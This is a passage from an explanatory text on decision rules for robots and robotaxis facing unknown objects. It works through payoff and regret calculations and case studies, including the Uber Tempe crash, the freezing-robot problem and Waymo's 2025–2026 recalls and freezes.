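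The longer the operator takes to answer, the more the robot loses by asking. Suppose it loses 2 points for each minute it waits, so the call that loses 4 points takes two minutes. If nobody answers, the robot gives up after five minutes, having lost 10 points, and creeps past. If the designer adds "the operator doesn't answer" as a state, the largest regret of asking is 10 + 20 = 30. Creeping past straight away has a largest regret of 20, so the minimax-regret robot no longer calls. Like the maximin robot, it gives up useful information because of one bad case, even if the operator nearly always answers.

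The designer can avoid this by assigning a probability, s, to the operator not answering, which she can estimate from the call log. The largest average regret of asking is then 4 + 26s, and the robot should call as long as s is below about 62%. She should update s as the fleet grows, because operators who help many robots at once will miss more calls.

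## What does caution cost machines in service?

A fleet that meets thousands of unknown objects will get close to the average result, while a robot's result on a single object depends on luck. At the estimated probabilities of 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, 1,000 flags come from about 960 harmless objects, 20 pieces of debris and 20 animals. A robot that identified every object correctly would score 28,920 points.

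| Response to every flag | Total payoff | Shortfall from perfect choice | Source of the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 28,920 | 28,800 from harmless objects, 120 from debris |
| Creep past | 22,760 | 6,160 | 5,760 from harmless objects, 400 from animals |
| Continue | 26,200 | 2,720 | 720 from debris, 2,000 from animals |

Stopping loses 30 points on each of 960 occasions, and nobody is likely to investigate any one of them. Continuing loses less than a tenth as much in total, but it means driving toward 20 animals at normal speed.

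Payoffs that accept this are of doubtful credibility. Compared with creeping, continuing gains 6 points on each harmless object and loses 80 on each animal. For every animal the robot hits, the operator gets 48 parcels delivered on time instead of slightly late, and few cities would license a robot on those terms. The table also counts the twentieth collision as no worse than the first, although a regulator may suspend the whole service. Suppose a suspension costs the operator 10,000 points and each animal hit has a 2% chance of causing one. That adds 200 points to the loss, so the payoff for driving at an animal becomes −300. Creep past overtakes Continue once that payoff falls below −272.

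The zero for Stop is doubtful too, because it assumes that a stationary machine harms nobody.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had built the self-driving system into a Volvo, with a person in the driver's seat to take over in emergencies. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

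The software labeled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", which meant unknown. It predicted an object's path from its recorded positions and the usual goal of that kind of object. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally continue along it. An "other" object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions.

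| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
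| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The woman was walking across the road, but the software never predicted that she would cross. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Yet it didn't need the right label to avoid her. If it had kept her earlier positions each time it changed her label, they would have shown something moving sideways towards the car's lane. A planner that kept and updated a belief, as in a POMDP, would not have started afresh at each new label.

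With their rule that "other" objects would be predicted to stay still, the designers in effect chose Continue for every unknown object beside the car's path.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the object. At 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible, and avoiding a collision would have required braking harder than the design allowed. The software then delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the driver time to take over. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The car travelled nearly 19 metres during that second, and the software did not warn the driver until the delay ended.

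Even then, the car didn't brake hard. The design allowed maximum braking only if it would prevent a collision, not if it would reduce the force of one. The software sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

A delay of this kind gives the system time to gather information, which can be worthwhile if nearly all alarms are false. Suppose that braking hard for nothing loses 1 point, and that waiting a second before a real collision loses 1,000. Waiting is then better only if fewer than about one alarm in 1,000 is real. Needless braking also has dangers. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's self-driving test cars, another vehicle rear-ended the test car, though not necessarily because the test car had braked suddenly. But fear of false alarms is a poor reason to withhold hard braking after the second of checking is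 over, because that part of the design treated a collision at 39 mph as no worse than one at 20.

The NTSB judged that a brief delay might be reasonable in a system still under development, but that this one reduced safety, particularly when combined with the rule against braking to soften a crash. It found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road. She was streaming a video on her phone, and an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. The investigators also blamed Uber's weak safety management, including its failure to guard against people's tendency to stop paying attention when automation usually works. The car's fallback was to hand over to a driver who had little to do for most of the journey.

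After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, allow for people crossing anywhere, and brake to soften an impact. It also gradually removed the one-second delay, and reported no increase in hard braking from false alarms. Uber may therefore have been able to limit such braking without the delay, though the software had improved in several ways at once. In a simulation of the crash, a version from September 2018 began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision.

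### The freezing robot

Robots that move through crowds are known to fail in the opposite way. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the "freezing robot" problem, in which the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe once the surroundings are complex enough, so the robot stands still or makes needless evasive movements.

Suppose the delivery robot is 0.6 metres wide and two people are walking towards it, side by side with their centres 2 metres apart. Each person is half a metre wide, so the gap between them is 1.5 metres. The robot can't tell whether they will drift sideways, and allows for up to 0.3 metres per second in either direction. The gap it can count on after t seconds is

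2 − 2 × (0.25 + 0.3t) = 1.5 − 0.6t

After 1.5 seconds, the guaranteed gap between the two people is only as wide as the robot. If the robot will take three seconds to reach them, no gap is guaranteed, even if they are in fact walking in straight lines. With more people on the pavement, the other gaps close in the same way. The planner assumes that each person independently moves to the worst place, as in a robust MDP with a rectangular uncertainty set.

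Trautman and Krause argue that better predictions would make the blocked areas smaller but would not address the main cause of the problem. In a dense crowd, even a perfect forecast of where each person would walk without the robot may leave no gap. People get through because they make room for one another, and a planner that predicts their movements separately from the robot's leaves this out. They propose predicting the movements of the robot and the people jointly. Trautman (2013) followed this up in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* with experiments on cooperation between people and robots.

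This remedy is risky when the object is unidentified, because it assumes the object will move aside. A pedestrian probably will, but a tortoise probably won't and a bag can't. A robot that has learned to rely on cooperation in crowds could therefore take too many risks around an unknown object.

Another approach is for the robot to act before it runs out of options. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts where pedestrians will walk, marks the area in which the robot might freeze, and steers the robot around it. Nobody has to make way for the robot, but it needs somewhere else to go.

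### Robotaxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark at major junctions. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) reported that some robotaxis from Alphabet's Waymo froze mid-ride, and that videos showed several stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

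The cars recognised the dark lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they are designed to treat such a junction as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car would occasionally send a request for a person to confirm that its choice was safe. The power cut caused a spike in these requests, and the resulting backlog left some cars waiting long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo had set up the checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its service was young.

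A small overload can cause long waits. Suppose ten people can each answer one request a minute. If eight requests arrive each minute, the cars hardly wait. If fifteen arrive, the queue grows by five a minute, so after half an hour 150 cars are waiting and a new request will take 15 minutes. A designer who used ordinary days to estimate the chance of an unanswered request would get a low figure. It would be too low for the day of the overload, because the same event triggered the cars' requests and kept the staff from answering them.

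Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, and that a system that treats each car as independent may struggle to clear such a jam. A payoff table for a single car leaves out this loss. If every stopped car lowers the payoff of each of the others by 1 point, ten stopped cars lose 90 points in total and a hundred lose 9,900.

Waymo eventually paused the service and directed its cars to pull over and park. It also began giving them information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions with unlit traffic lights "more decisively", which in practice means with fewer requests for confirmation. This is sensible if the confirmations rarely changed what a car did. Waymo's account omits how often they did and how many cars got stuck.

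### Cars that recognised a hazard and drove on

The robotaxi failures of 2025 and 2026 also include cars that moved when they should have stayed put. Better recognition would not have helped in some of these cases.

In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles over their behaviour near school buses. US drivers must generally stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing. Waymo's cars stopped or began to stop, but then drove on too early. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US regulator of vehicle safety. The cars had a feature to keep them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. When the software calculated that a waiting car might be in the way, it prioritized moving on over staying still.

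The feature, meant to prevent needless obstruction, had caused no such trouble until August 2025, when a new release changed a different part of the software, which predicted the intentions of other road users. The software then became more likely to classify the car as obstructing a bus, and this made the feature dangerous. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions, and by 17 November it had changed the priority in every car.

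A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Most of the incidents the agency is examining happened after Waymo had reported the problem fixed.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a flooded road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, but it only slowed down and drove in. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because, as it stated in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), they might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads.

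Choosing an intermediate speed doesn't always lead to intermediate consequences. Slowing down softens a collision with an animal, but it helps less in water deep enough to make the car lose control. Suppose the payoffs in shallow water are 30 for continuing, 24 for slowing and 0 for stopping, and those in deep water are −100, −95 and 0. The largest regrets are then 100 for continuing, 95 for slowing and 30 for stopping, so minimax regret picks Stop.

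Waymo's interim remedy restricted where and when its cars could drive, so that they would be less likely to encounter a flooded high-speed road. It didn't depend on the cars making a better choice once they reached the water.

### Closed roads

The construction-zone recalls of 2026 involved both kinds of failure. In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a human driver. Its account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 entries into construction zones. Six were in Phoenix in April, when cars drove past ramp-closure signs they did not recognise. The Phoenix entries were failures of recognition, so a better decision rule would not have helped.

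The other seven were in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. The cars drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo said they had failed to recognise the zone "and/or" given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. In the second explanation, the cars chose badly between hazards. For example, a car that swerves into a coned-off lane to avoid a slow lorry may escape the danger it detects but enter a worse one.

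Waymo's remedy improved the recognition of construction zones and raised their priority relative to other hazards. It also made the cars slow down when they detect that they may be in one. This last change is the most relevant to an unknown object because it lets a car respond to a possibility without first confirming it. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June.

By autumn, Waymo cars were entering closed lanes again. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a later recall notice that lists at least eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to keep cars away from closed lanes, but according to the notice, three more drove into coned-off lanes within days.

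California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. According to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), it acted after three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the department also cited a car on Highway 280 that had tried to pass police vehicles during a traffic break. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide. A few dozen errors closed every freeway to the fleet, including those where the cars had driven well. A payoff table for single encounters leaves out this kind of loss.

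On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One was for closed freeway lanes, and the company was still working on the remedy. The other was for junctions where police direct traffic by hand, and it followed a collision. Claims Journal reports that the car was obeying an officer's directions when something briefly blocked its view of the officer. A human driver would normally assume that the officer was still there. As in Tempe, the right action depended on remembering what the sensors had detected a moment earlier.

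A machine can face an unfamiliar situation even when every object in it is familiar. In a traffic break, for example, police cars weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls meeting one for the first time, having no idea what it was, and staying behind the police car anyway. An object classifier might flag nothing as unknown in this scene, but the police cars' movements have an unfamiliar meaning that changes what the robotaxi should do.

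The recall filings can't show whether robotaxis are reckless on the whole, because they list failures without giving the number of closed lanes, school buses and floods that the cars handled correctly. Waymo says its cars cause far fewer injuries than human drivers do. The filings also underrepresent excessive caution, since a car that drives into a construction zone leads to a recall, while one that stops unnecessarily usually just annoys its passenger and other drivers. Setting a robot's caution by counting recalls would therefore make it stop too often.

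### What the rules ask of a fallback action

Standards for automated vehicles describe the fallback as reaching a "minimal risk condition". Federal guidance from 2017 lists it among twelve safety elements that developers should consider, but compliance is voluntary. In March 2018, Arizona began requiring companies that tested cars with nobody inside to declare in writing that the cars could reach this condition, though the NTSB found that the state had no process for checking. Uber did not have to file a declaration because its cars carried a driver.

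Arizona's order defines the condition as a "reasonably safe state, such as bringing the vehicle to a complete stop", after a failure that leaves the system unable to drive. The definition doesn't cover a car that has working sensors but can't identify an object ahead, because that car has not broken down. Its only example of a safe state is a stop, and it doesn't specify where the car should stop.

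The second gap also exists in J3016, a widely used standard from the engineering body SAE International that sorts automated vehicles into six levels. At level 3, a person has to be ready to take over, while at level 4 the system must reach a minimal risk condition by itself. Smith has argued for years that a state should have to meet some minimum of safety to count as a minimal risk condition. On his view, a car that stops in a live traffic lane to wait for remote help, when a human driver would not stop there, arguably belongs at level 3. Classifying such cars at level 3 would give companies a reason to find them a better place to wait.

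Emergency officials in California can now order automated vehicles to leave or avoid an area, according to the California DMV's reasons for the regulations. Sierra Daily News reports that cars already inside must leave, and that the company may lose its permit if its cars disobey. A car that stops in such an area because it meets something unknown, and waits for somebody to answer, would break the rule and might block a fire engine.

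Stopping is also dangerous on a fast road, where the driver behind may not react in time, and in rising water. A Waymo car was stranded in a flood in Atlanta for almost an hour, according to Carscoops' *Waymo's Self-Driving Brain Can't Spot A Closed Freeway*. In each of these places, the payoff for Stop depends more on the surroundings than on the unknown object.

Suppose the delivery robot is halfway across a street when it detects an unknown shape on the ramp to the far pavement. Stopping in traffic has a payoff of −50 whatever the shape is, and going back to the near pavement has a payoff of −8. The other payoffs are as before.

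| Act | Harmless | Debris | Animal | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 30 | −30 | −100 | −100 | 92 |
| Creep past | 24 | 6 | −20 | −20 | 12 |
| Stop in the road | −50 | −50 | −50 | −50 | 80 |
| Go back | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | 38 |

Going back dominates stopping, so the robot can rule out stopping. Under maximin it now goes back, and under minimax regret it creeps past. A robot programmed to halt at every unknown flag would stop anyway, although no reasonable rule would choose that.

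The robot may not be able to go back if a van has pulled up behind it. The designer can reduce this risk by having the robot inspect the far ramp before it leaves the near pavement, where stopping still has a payoff of 0.
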